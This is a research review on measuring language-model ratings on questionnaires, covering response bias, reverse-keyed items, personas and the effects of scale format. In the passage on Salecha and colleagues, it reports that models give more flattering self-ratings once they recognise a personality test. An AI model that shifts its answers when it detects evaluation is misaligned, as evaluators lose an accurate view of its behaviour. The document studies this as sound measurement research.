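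This benchmark averages each model's ratings over normal and inverted scales, so a high number means agreement in some prompts and disagreement in others. Averaging cancels out a tendency to pick numbers that are too high. Suppose a model's real position is 5 on a seven-point scale, but it tends to answer one point too high. On the normal scale it answers 6. On the inverted scale its position corresponds to 3, so it answers 4, which converts back to 4 on the normal scale. The average of 6 and 4 is 5, the model's real position. A model that always answers 6, whatever the scale means, would get 6 on the normal scale and 2 after converting its inverted rating, which average to 4, the midpoint.

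Under this method, a preference for high or low numbers can therefore make a model look neutral but can't create a leaning. That makes the leanings more convincing, but an average near the midpoint is harder to interpret because it could come from a balanced view, from always choosing 4, or from always choosing the same number at one end.

### How far do the findings conflict?

A model can take a side on every statement without ever using the ends of the scale. If a model answered 5 out of 7 to every statement, the Greatest Good Benchmark would correctly record a leaning, and the Lithuanian audit would correctly record an unusually narrow spread. GPT-5.4 mini's persona answers were close to this pattern, with a third at the midpoint and nearly all the rest one or two steps away.

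A statistically significant leaning can also be very slight. Suppose a model gives fifteen 4s and five 5s on a seven-point scale. Its average of 4.25 is significantly different from the neutral 4 on a standard test (p ≈ 0.02) because the answers vary so little. The direction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the result doesn't show that the leaning is strong or that the model would act on it.

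The subject matter also differs. Developers have obvious reasons to shape how a model answers questions about equality or harming people, but few reasons to shape its answers about organisational change. The role differs too, because a model playing a Lithuanian manager has to predict what someone else would say from a short profile. Its narrow answers may reflect how little information the profile gives, so they are poor evidence about whether the model has views of its own.

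A smaller disagreement remains about the answers models give without a persona. The European study suggests that a few models favour the middle, while the two benchmarks find leanings in most. Both results could be right if the habit varies by model and topic, but none of the studies gave the same models the same items with and without a persona. That comparison would help explain narrow persona answers. A general habit of mild answering would be the likelier cause if a model's own answers were just as narrow, and guessing would be likelier if they weren't.

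## How much of a model's rating is response style?

An apparent preference can also come from a response style, such as a habit of agreeing. Meyer and colleagues used reverse-keyed items to estimate how much of the difference between models comes from item content and how much from a habit of choosing high or low answers.

They gave 56 models 29 instruments, meaning questionnaires or tasks that each measure one trait. Five were the personality scales mentioned earlier, and 24 measured appetite for risk, some with questions and some with choices between gambles. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk. The models answered for themselves, and in the main test they saw each item in a fresh conversation.

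### Splitting a rating into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each rating with an equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

- x is the rating.
- m is the midpoint, which is 3 on a 1 to 5 scale.
- k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item.
- θ (theta) is the respondent's trait, on the same scale as the ratings.
- b is the respondent's bias. A positive b raises every rating and a negative b lowers every rating, whatever the item says.
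- ε (epsilon) is noise that affects one answer only.

On a 1 to 5 scale, the equation reduces to θ + b for a forward-keyed item and 6 − θ + b for a reverse-keyed one, plus noise. The trait pushes the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, and the two averages are then enough to calculate both quantities:

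trait = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − 3

Suppose respondent A averages 4.2 on forward-keyed neuroticism items and 1.8 on reverse-keyed ones. A's trait score is the scale midpoint of 3 plus half the difference between the two averages, which gives 4.2. A's bias is half their sum minus the midpoint, which gives 0. Respondent B also averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items but 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, for a trait score of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0. B's trait score is barely above the midpoint, and B's high forward-keyed average mostly reflects a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both respondents 4.2.

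The table adds two more invented respondents.

| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worries | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| B tends to agree | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.0 |
| C tends to disagree | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | −1.0 |
| D always answers 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

B and C have the same trait score, but forward-keyed items alone would put them two points apart.

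### How much of the difference between models is bias?

If respondents differ mainly in their traits, those with high forward means should have low reverse means, so the two means will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, those with high forward means should also have high reverse means, and the correlation will be positive. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. For the other four traits, it was between −0.69 and −0.75 among people and between +0.61 and +0.81 among models.

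Under the equation, bias's share of the variation between respondents is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, that gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% between models. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the range for models only slightly, to 78% to 87%.

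Bias explains 81% to 90% of the differences between models' ratings, not of any one rating. If every model had an agreeableness of exactly 4.5 and their biases varied by a tenth of a point, bias would explain all of the variation even though each rating mostly reflected the trait. The actual models differed from this example because their trait scores clustered near the midpoint.

Some of that clustering is a mathematical consequence of bias. Ratings can't go above 5 or below 1, so a respondent with a bias of 1.5 can't have a trait score above 3.5 or below 2.5. In the extreme case, a model that always answers 5 gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 2. A strong bias can therefore hide a trait as well as distort it. The equation doesn't account for this because it assumes that trait and bias are independent.

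The percentages also come mostly from small models. Forty-six of the 56 were open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, and half of those had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Larger open-weight models had slightly smaller biases, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant for any trait. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, which the researchers tested in April and May 2026. They were less biased than the open-weight models, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

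Meyer and colleagues also found that the proprietary models were clearly more biased than the average human, whose bias they calculated from the mean answers of the whole sample. But averaging cancels out opposite biases, so this comparison makes people look less biased than they individually are. It is fairer to say that leading models in spring 2026 had biases that overlapped with those of ordinary people, but that the differences between those models were still weak evidence about their traits. The correlation between forward and reverse means remained positive for the ten proprietary models, although ten is too few for a precise estimate.

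### Why consistency falls when items are reversed

In the equation, a forward-keyed answer is θ + b, and a reverse-keyed answer becomes θ − b once a researcher subtracts it from 6. The trait therefore makes all items agree, while the bias makes items agree if they have the same keying and disagree if they have opposite keying.

On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, bias is indistinguishable from consistency. If the questionnaire is balanced, bias makes some pairs of items agree and others disagree, and the disagreement slightly outweighs the agreement. With five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, 25 of the 45 pairs contain one of each, so a group whose members differ only in bias will have a negative average correlation between items, and alpha can fall below zero.

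The 29 instruments fit this pattern closely. The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, up to half, the less consistent the models' answers were. The correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the models' consistency fell to about zero, and alpha was −0.52 on one task. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on the forward-keyed instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones.

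The instruments compared here also differ in subject and format, so the comparison alone can't show that reversing the items caused the drop. But the researchers ruled out several other explanations. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in ten set-ups, which varied the order of the options, whether models could see earlier items, and whether they wrote an answer or the researchers read their probabilities. Difficulty with the word "not" doesn't explain the personality results either. Removing reverse-keyed items that contained a negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse means by at most 0.08.

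A researcher can therefore change a model's apparent personality by choosing which items to include. Meyer and colleagues calculated separate profiles from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the two differed for every model. The problem also affected choices between gambles. A model that habitually picks option B looks like a risk-taker if B is always the riskier gamble, and cautious if A is. The average bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30), so replacing ratings with choices does not remove the problem unless the option labels are balanced too.

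Researchers also need to convert answers to reverse-keyed items correctly. For 13 such items, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's first audit of simulated employees compared human employees' converted answers with the models' unconverted ones. Their follow-up corrected the scoring, which changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion. Conversion doesn't affect the share of answers at the midpoint or the combined share at the two ends, because it leaves 3s unchanged and swaps 1s with 5s.

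### Is the bias a tendency to agree?

Acquiescence may well affect individual models, since developers train chatbots to be agreeable, but it can't explain the pattern as a whole. A shared tendency to agree would give most models a positive bias, and Meyer and colleagues found both positive and negative biases. Some models behaved like B in the table and others like C.

Random noise doesn't explain it either, because a model's bias was fairly stable within one type of instrument, and the cause is unknown. The bias was less stable between questionnaires and tasks, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

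An earlier test found only positive biases. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. All three tended to agree with opposite statements, for example that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their "agree bias", which is twice Meyer and colleagues' b, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, so b would be 0.3 and 0.75. The average for about a million people was close to zero, but individuals varied enough that GPT-4's result wasn't statistically significant. Three models are too few to show that positive biases are typical, and all three are now old.

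Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for the bias in five models acting as annotators. The models judged legal texts in nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In the neutral version of a question, the model chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A model biased toward saying yes should answer "yes" to "Is this clause valid?" more often than it chooses "valid" in the neutral version.

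In English, the models did the opposite. GPT-4o chose the second label on 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions, but answered "no" 2,145 times when asked whether the first label applied. The other four models shifted in the same direction. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In the English "disagree" version, four of the five models also answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second label in the neutral version. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

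The counts for the "disagree" version don't support that conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing the first label, which GPT-4o did 2,129 times in the neutral version. If GPT-4o were consistent, it would have answered "no" 2,129 times, and if it favoured the word "no", it would have done so more often. It answered "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models' counts were also lower than in the neutral version. All five models therefore chose the first label less often in each of these English versions than in the neutral one.

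That pattern looks more like a reluctance to endorse a statement than a preference for "no". It could also mean that the models favoured whichever label came first in the neutral version, which would make the baseline too high. Either way, the study doesn't support the idea that these models agree too readily, at least when judging legal texts in English. Braun tried only one wording for each version, so different prompts might change the result.

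*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including ones that reason before answering, can still lean heavily towards one answer on yes/no questions. These leanings may be easier to remove than a trait, because earlier research on text classification improved accuracy by measuring which answer a model preferred on a prompt without content and correcting for that preference.

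### What reverse-keyed items cannot detect

Respondent D in the table always answers 3 and gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 0. Someone who is truly neutral would get the same scores, so reversal can't distinguish the two.

The bias score also misses a weaker pull towards the midpoint. Suppose respondent A starts to hedge and moves every answer halfway to 3. A's forward mean falls from 4.2 to 3.6 and the reverse mean rises from 1.8 to 2.4. The trait score falls to 3.6 and the bias is still 0, so the hedging looks like a milder trait. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out midpoint and extreme responding, and that including them would require more carefully designed instruments. The narrow answers in the previous section could therefore come from models whose measured bias is zero.

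The test also misses socially desirable responding. A respondent who wants to look agreeable agrees with "I care about others" and disagrees with "I insult people". Averages of 4.4 and 1.6 on such items give a trait score of 4.4 and a measured bias of zero, whether or not the respondent is kind. So the 10% to 19% of the variation between models that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits may include differences in socially desirable responding.

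In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, with a new conversation for each batch. When they increased the batch size from 1 question to 20, GPT-4 rated itself more favourably. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Other models shifted less. Between batches of 1 and 10, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

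The researchers think models give more desirable answers when they can tell they are taking a personality test. When shown five questions at once, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 it was taking such a survey, its answers to single questions shifted about as much as when it saw five questions at once.

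The effect of batch size may also come from response style. GPT-4's scores from single questions were all between 2.87 and 3.64, and a model that agrees with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike will score near 3. In a larger batch, the model can see contradictory statements together and answer them consistently, which would move its scores away from the midpoint. But this can't explain why naming the survey had the same effect when the model saw only one question, so some of the shift probably does come from the model recognising a test.

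Acquiescence can't explain the whole shift either. When Salecha and colleagues worded every item in the positive direction, GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.15 standard deviations, almost as much as with the standard questionnaire. When they reversed every item, the answers still shifted by 0.54. Rewording the items and changing their order made little difference. Alpha was above 0.8 for every trait, so the answers were reliable by the usual standard, even though a model's score depended heavily on how many questions it saw at once.

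### Can suitable prompts produce valid trait scores?

The main opposing case comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which found that some models give reliable and valid personality scores when prompted in a particular way. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), makes the same claim for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

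The researchers gave 18 models the same 300-item questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues used. To get varied answers from each model, they combined 50 short descriptions of a person, such as "I like to remodel homes", with 25 combinations of instructions and answer formats. This produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model, so the results describe how models answer when given a persona. The researchers scored each item separately by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options.

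The best models did well on several checks:

- Reliability was high. Alpha and two related measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained to follow instructions. Its counterpart without that training had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67.
- Scores agreed across questionnaires. For the largest Flan-PaLM and GPT-4o, scores on a trait had an average correlation of 0.90 with scores for the same trait on a different 44-item questionnaire. For the Llama 2 models without instruction training, the correlation was about zero.
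- Scores were related to other measures in expected ways. For example, simulated respondents with higher agreeableness scores reported less aggression.

Bias can't explain the high reliability. Each trait in the 300-item questionnaire has 60 items, and 40% to 60% of them are reverse-keyed. Even with 40% reversed, respondents who differed only in bias would produce an alpha of at most about 0.59. The simulated respondents must therefore have differed in something related to the items' content. Meyer and colleagues' warning about questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items doesn't apply to this result.

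The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Meyer and colleagues compared models with each other, using one default answer per item from each. Serapio-García and colleagues compared personas played by the same model. Suppose a model has a bias of +1 whichever persona it plays. A persona with a trait of 2.2 then averages 3.2 on forward-keyed items and 4.8 on reverse-keyed items, while a persona with a trait of 3.8 averages 4.8 and 3.2. The personas differ consistently on every item, so alpha is high. The bias doesn't affect alpha because it is the same for both personas, but it would distort a comparison with another model that has a different bias.

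It is less clear that the personas varied on five separate traits. For the largest Flan-PaLM, scores for the same trait on two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. The average for different traits was 0.51 lower, at about 0.39, ignoring sign. It was about 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that some personas came across as better people than others, which would raise their scores on all the desirable traits. Serapio-García and colleagues' main checks allow some overlap between traits, so a model can pass them without clearly separating the five.

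Sühr and colleagues looked for the five traits directly. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas and analysed which answers varied together. In people, the answers form five groups, one for each trait. None of the models produced that structure, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The five groups found in people's answers can therefore be missing when a model plays the respondents. This doesn't refute Serapio-García and colleagues' result, because the test had far fewer simulated respondents and used a different questionnaire.

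Serapio-García and colleagues also checked whether scores matched behaviour. They told models to play people with specified levels of a trait, such as "extremely anxious", and had them write social media posts. Software then estimated the writer's personality from the posts. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the same personality description appeared in both prompts, so the correlation shows that a model can follow that description in two tasks, not that a score from a model without a persona would predict how that model writes.

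These results therefore support using questionnaires to check whether a model is playing an assigned personality, but not to rank models by how conscientious or agreeable they are by default.

### Differences that are not response style

Meyer and colleagues don't conclude that models lack dispositions. They tested only personality and risk, and many of the items only suit someone living a human life, such as "I like to go to parties". Another kind of rating might reveal differences that these instruments miss.

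Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences in ratings of words. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how moral, exciting or concrete they are, and repeated each rating five times. Because every model rated the same words, the researchers could divide the variation into four parts:

- consensus, when the models agree that one word is more exciting than another
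- bias, when one model gives higher ratings to all words
- individuality, when one model rates a particular word higher than the consensus and its own bias would predict
- noise, when a model changes its rating on repetition

Consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variation on average and individuality for 16.9%. Individuality ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it is associated with a gender. It was far above chance on every quality. It was also consistent across qualities, in that a model's unusual ratings on one quality were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the others than from other models' unusual ratings.

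This is good evidence that models differ in ways that a general preference for high or low numbers can't explain. But it required a very large number of ratings, and the models were judging words, not reporting what they want or value. A model that rates "gambling" as unusually exciting may be no more inclined to take risks than the others, and Kriegmair and Wulff have not yet tested whether the differences in ratings predict behaviour.

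## How does the design of the scale change a model's answer?

A researcher can change a model's rating of an item just by presenting the answer options differently. "Strongly agree" can come first or last, have the number 1 or 5 next to it, and be one of four options or one of ten. A respondent with a settled view should give roughly the same answer in all of these formats.

*Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models from four families on 1,235 opinion questions. Each model came in a base form, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned form, trained further to follow requests. The study paired each question with five reworded answer scales and six orderings of the options, and used four formats for the labels. The base models favoured options early in the list, their answers depended on the labels, and some answers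 flipped from one side of a question to the other. Instruction tuning cut the variance in answers by about half, but because variance is a squared quantity, the typical deviation fell by only about 30%.

Earlier models also reacted to format, but not in the way people do. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models with changes to survey questions that are known to shift people's answers. For example, one question asked how big a problem it is that people are too easily offended, and they reversed the order of the options, which ran from "major problem" to "not a problem". The models' answers generally didn't shift the way people's do. Survey research on people can therefore suggest which changes to test, but it doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond.

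### How many options?

The reliability of human ratings generally improves as the number of options increases from two to about five or seven, then levels off because few people can distinguish a 7 from an 8.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the number of points on a scale changes models' ratings. GPT-4o rewrote 600 cover letters, 100 for each of six cultural dimensions, in two opposing styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then rated the letters on scales with 4, 5 or 6 points. After the ratings were converted to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the three scales' averages was between 0.031 and 0.088, or 0.12 to 0.35 of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant for five of the six dimensions. Telling the model to answer as a hiring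 manager, an applicant or a career coach had a much larger effect on three of the dimensions, between 0.29 and 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 measure.

Scale length can change the distribution of answers without changing the conclusion. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) had three small models rate statements such as "The boy is bad at math" on scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points. The distributions differed with length, and the two-point scale stood out from the rest. But length had no systematic effect on the amount of gender bias measured.

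Long scales may also look less reliable than they are. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models without personas 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each model answered each version of a question 25 times. They counted how often a change to the question left the distribution of answers exactly the same. This happened less often on longer scales for nearly all the models, so the researchers recommend short scales. However, their test counts a one-step move as a failure on any scale, though one step is a ninth of the range on a ten-point scale and a third on a four-point scale.

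*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) also measured how consistently models answered repeated questions about healthcare decisions. The median share of a model's answers that fell on its most common option was 68% to 84% on five-point questions and 63% to 73% on seven-point ones. The seven-point figures are lower partly because there were more options to choose from, and the two scales were also used for different questions.

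### With or without a midpoint

When a scale offers a midpoint, some people choose it, but this usually has little effect on the balance of answers between the two sides of the scale. With models, the effect of offering a midpoint depends on the model and the question.

Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option to scales that lacked one and removed it from scales that had one. With a middle option, the average answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B were closer to the centre on every length of scale. The smaller models were inconsistent overall, but all nine were closer to the centre on the five-point scale than on the four-point scale. On scales with eleven options, every model except the smallest chose the middle more often than any other option. The shift in the averages is weak evidence of a bias towards the middle, because almost any use of a new middle option will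 pull an average towards it. Removing the "don't know" option had less effect, although two of the smaller models then moved slightly towards the centre.

Khan and colleagues found the most extreme result. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in one country with saving lives in another, for every pair among 11 countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle every time. On a four-point scale without that option, its average ratings put the countries in a hierarchy. Whether a paper reports that the model is perfectly impartial or that it values some nationalities above others could therefore depend only on whether the scale has a middle option.

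By contrast, Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the three models rarely chose the midpoint where it seemed to be the right answer. Some of their stories contained no information about whether the boy or the girl was bad at math, but the models still gave ratings on one side of the midpoint or the other. These ratings largely cancelled out, so the average bias was close to zero even though many individual answers followed the stereotype. As the researchers acknowledge, strong disagreement is ambiguous here. It could mean that the model is rating the boy as good at math, or that it is rejecting a claim the story doesn't support.

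### The order of the options

People tend to favour the early options in a list they read and the last options in a list they hear. All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last options, although the researchers had expected them to favour the early ones. When an answer such as "very important" was moved from the start of the list to the end, the models chose it more often. The median increase was 82%, and the range was from 5% to more than 2,000% (for Llama 3.1 8B).

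It isn't clear that position alone caused this. The researchers describe the reversal as changing what the numbers mean, so that 1 goes from "very important" to "not important", but in their example each number moves with its words. If the numbers changed meaning, some of the apparent preference for the last option could be a preference for high numbers.

The table shows how often five of the models gave exactly the same distribution of answers after three changes to the options.

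| Model | Order reversed | "Don't know" removed | Midpoint added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 81% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 39% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 11% | 3% |

The bottom rows exaggerate the effect of format. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering 4 and a 40% chance of answering 3. If a researcher asks it the same question in two batches of 25, the batches will have the same number of 4s only about one time in nine. The smaller models gave more varied answers to a repeated question, so they would often have failed this test even if the researchers had changed nothing.

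Khan and colleagues found order effects in larger models. They gave their five models 180 questions from international surveys, with the options in ascending or descending order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in a model's answers was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries' answers. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seems to agree with.

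The effects of option order don't all go in one direction. The base models that Kandlinger and colleagues tested favoured early options, while the nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested, all instruction-tuned, favoured late ones. When Merzlyakova and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options, no single order consistently brought the models' answers closest to people's. Researchers can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount, so it is safer to ask each item with its options in more than one order.

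### Numbers, letters or no labels

People read meaning into the labels on a scale. For example, they tend to give higher ratings on a scale from −5 to 5 than on one from 0 to 10, because they read negative numbers as failure and 0 as only an absence of success.

A model that answers with a label must work out which option fits and also which label belongs to that option in the prompt. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. But labels also have associations from the training text, where 5 usually means more than 1 and A usually comes first. If the options are in random order, "strongly agree" might be option 2 and "disagree" option 5. The usual meaning of a label then conflicts with its meaning in the prompt, and the model may output a label that doesn't match the option it would otherwise favour.

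Kandlinger and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models answered more consistently without labels when the options were in random order. They attribute this, one of their more surprising results, to symbol-binding conflicts. When the options have no labels, a model can answer in the words of the option without matching it to a symbol. The finding applies to random orders, and in an ordinary scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) there is much less for the labels to conflict with.

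A test on a different kind of model supports this explanation. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 191 questions about images, with the answer options arranged in a total of 2,736 orders. It scored the model either by the letter it favoured or by the option text it favoured. Scoring the text was more consistent, even with the letters still in the prompt, and removing the letters improved consistency further. But the order of the options still affected the answers, so using a single order isn't safe even without labels.

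Replacing the labels with other symbols can introduce new associations. *ABCD* (2026) used the same symbol, such as a dash or an "X", for every option. The researchers suggest that "X" may have biased the results because it often marks a wrong answer, and they recommend labels with as little meaning as possible.

When Khan and colleagues asked five models to answer with the text of an option instead of its number, the answers of all five changed significantly.

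### Which end of the scale means agreement?

The polarity of a scale is whether high numbers mean agreement or disagreement. Inverting the polarity differs from reverse-keying, which rewords the statement and keeps the scale the same. Some people don't notice that a scale is inverted and answer as if 5 still meant "strongly agree". In Merzlyakova and colleagues' experiment, polarity affected the models' ratings less than the number of options did.

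Many experiments can't separate the effect of a scale's polarity (which end has the high numbers) from the effect of the order of its options. When Khan and colleagues reversed their scales, "very important" moved from first to last, and its number changed from 1 to 4. A bias towards the last option or towards high numbers would have shifted answers towards "very important". Separating the two biases requires four versions of the scale, combining each order of the labels with each direction of numbering.

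| | "Strongly agree" listed last | "Strongly agree" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 means strongly agree | 1 strongly disagree … 5 strongly agree | 5 strongly agree … 1 strongly disagree |
| 1 means strongly agree | 5 strongly disagree … 1 strongly agree | 1 strongly agree … 5 strongly disagree |

A scale can be written in four versions by varying whether "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" comes last and which of the two has the highest number. A model that always picks the last option will strongly agree in the two versions where "strongly agree" comes last and strongly disagree in the other two. A model that always picks the highest number will likewise switch its answer when the numbering is reversed. Only a model that responds to the words will give the same answer in all four versions.

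### The wording of the question

Small changes in wording can shift people's reported attitudes, but people generally ignore typos. Models can be sensitive to both. Rupprecht and colleagues found that for most models, paraphrasing a whole question changed the answers more than replacing five words with synonyms did. Among the typos, replacing a letter with a wrong one had a larger effect than swapping two letters. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together had the largest effect. Researchers who test these changes one at a time may therefore underestimate how much the answers can vary.

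Some rewordings make little difference. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) used models to predict people's survey answers from their earlier ones, and tried four wordings of an instruction to be a consistent respondent. The results barely differed between the four. Telling the models to be inconsistent did change the results, so they weren't ignoring the instruction. The test didn't involve rewording the survey questions.

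Asking a model to compare two items instead of rating each separately is a bigger change. Khan and colleagues had models either rate their preference between two cover letters on a five-point scale or rate each letter separately. They put both sets of results on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of switching formats ranged from 0.025 to 0.168 across six cultural dimensions and was statistically significant for three of them. Their formula multiplies each format's average by that format's share of the sample, so if the two shares were equal, the actual gaps between the averages are twice these figures.

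The separate ratings clustered more tightly around neutral, perhaps partly because of how the scores are calculated. A slight preference in the direct comparison is one step out of a possible two, or 0.5. If a model rates the letters 4 and 3 separately, the difference is one step out of a possible four, or 0.25. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, a model with the same mild preference would look more neutral when it rated the letters separately.

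### Why do some studies find stable scores?

*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known contrary result. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and three other models a 44-item personality questionnaire in 2,500 versions, which combined five sets of instructions, five paraphrases of the items, ten languages, five kinds of label and two orders. GPT-3.5's scores for the five traits had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the versions, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 across people. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire is satisfactorily reliable for GPT-3.5, but they don't claim that it is valid.

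Differences between people are a lenient standard, because one person's scores should vary much less over repeated tests than scores vary between people. A fairer comparison uses the questionnaire's retest reliability. If that is 0.8, which would be respectable, and the standard deviation between people is 0.7, one person's scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 × √(1 − 0.8), or 0.31. By this standard, GPT-3.5's trait scores still look about as stable as a person's.

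A stable trait score doesn't mean that single ratings are stable, however, because each score is an average of 8 to 10 items. Suppose a change of format moves each of nine ratings up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Their average then moves with a standard deviation of only 0.9 ÷ √9, or 0.3 points. Huang, Jiao and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with single ratings that typically move by almost a full point. Even larger shifts can cancel out completely if they affect every rating equally and half the items are reverse-keyed.

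Averaging ratings over different versions of the scale hides even more of the design's effect. If a model answers 5 whenever "strongly agree" comes last and 1 whenever it comes first, its average over the two orders will be 3 every time a researcher repeats the whole experiment.

Earlier research found that GPT-3.5's personality varied between three sets of instructions. Huang, Jiao and colleagues suggest this was because the earlier researchers used the most likely answer to each item instead of the average. If so, both findings can be true, since a small change in probabilities can switch the most likely answer from 3 to 4 while barely changing the average.

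An average can also hide exceptions. They identified 77 of the 2,500 versions as outliers and associated nearly all of them with numerical labels, a scale on which 1 meant strong agreement, and prompts in Arabic or Chinese. Only 50 versions had all three features, so at least 27 of the outliers lacked one or more of them. Still, the pattern suggests that GPT-3.5 sometimes used the numbers' usual meanings instead of the ones the scale assigned, as one would expect from a symbol-binding conflict.

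Personas can outweigh these effects. When Huang, Jiao and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to portray someone very high or very low on a trait, its scores fell at opposite ends of the range across the different formats. Less direct ways to assign a personality, such as including a short biography, didn't work.

Studies of values and opinions also find that models are more consistent overall than on particular questions. Moore, Deshpande and Yang found in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that large models were relatively consistent across paraphrases, formats and translations of 8,000 questions. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* tested more than thirty models with different answer orders and symbols, and found that larger instruction-tuned models were more consistent. All the models gave the same answer to some questions in every format, but their answers to other questions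 were split. An overall consistency score therefore depends on how many questions of each kind a questionnaire contains.

Format may matter less than which model the researcher picks. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models for the probability that a traveller would fly to each of 300 airports. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, three sizes of Llama differed from each other by 0.36 to 0.50, while changes to the prompt produced differences of 0.13 to 0.33. The gap between the two largest models was too close to the largest prompt effects to say which mattered more.

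Those prompt changes included the traveller's age and education, which should affect the answer. Paraphrasing alone changed the summary statistics by only about 10% on average. The study supports treating the choice of model as an important variable, but it didn't use rating scales, where shuffled labels and missing midpoints cause many of the problems.

### Designing a scale for a model

Larger, instruction-tuned models are generally steadier than small or untuned ones. But the strongest models in the experiments on order and midpoints date from 2024 and early 2025, so there is little direct evidence on how much scale design affects current leading models. Until there is more, researchers can vary the format and measure the effect.

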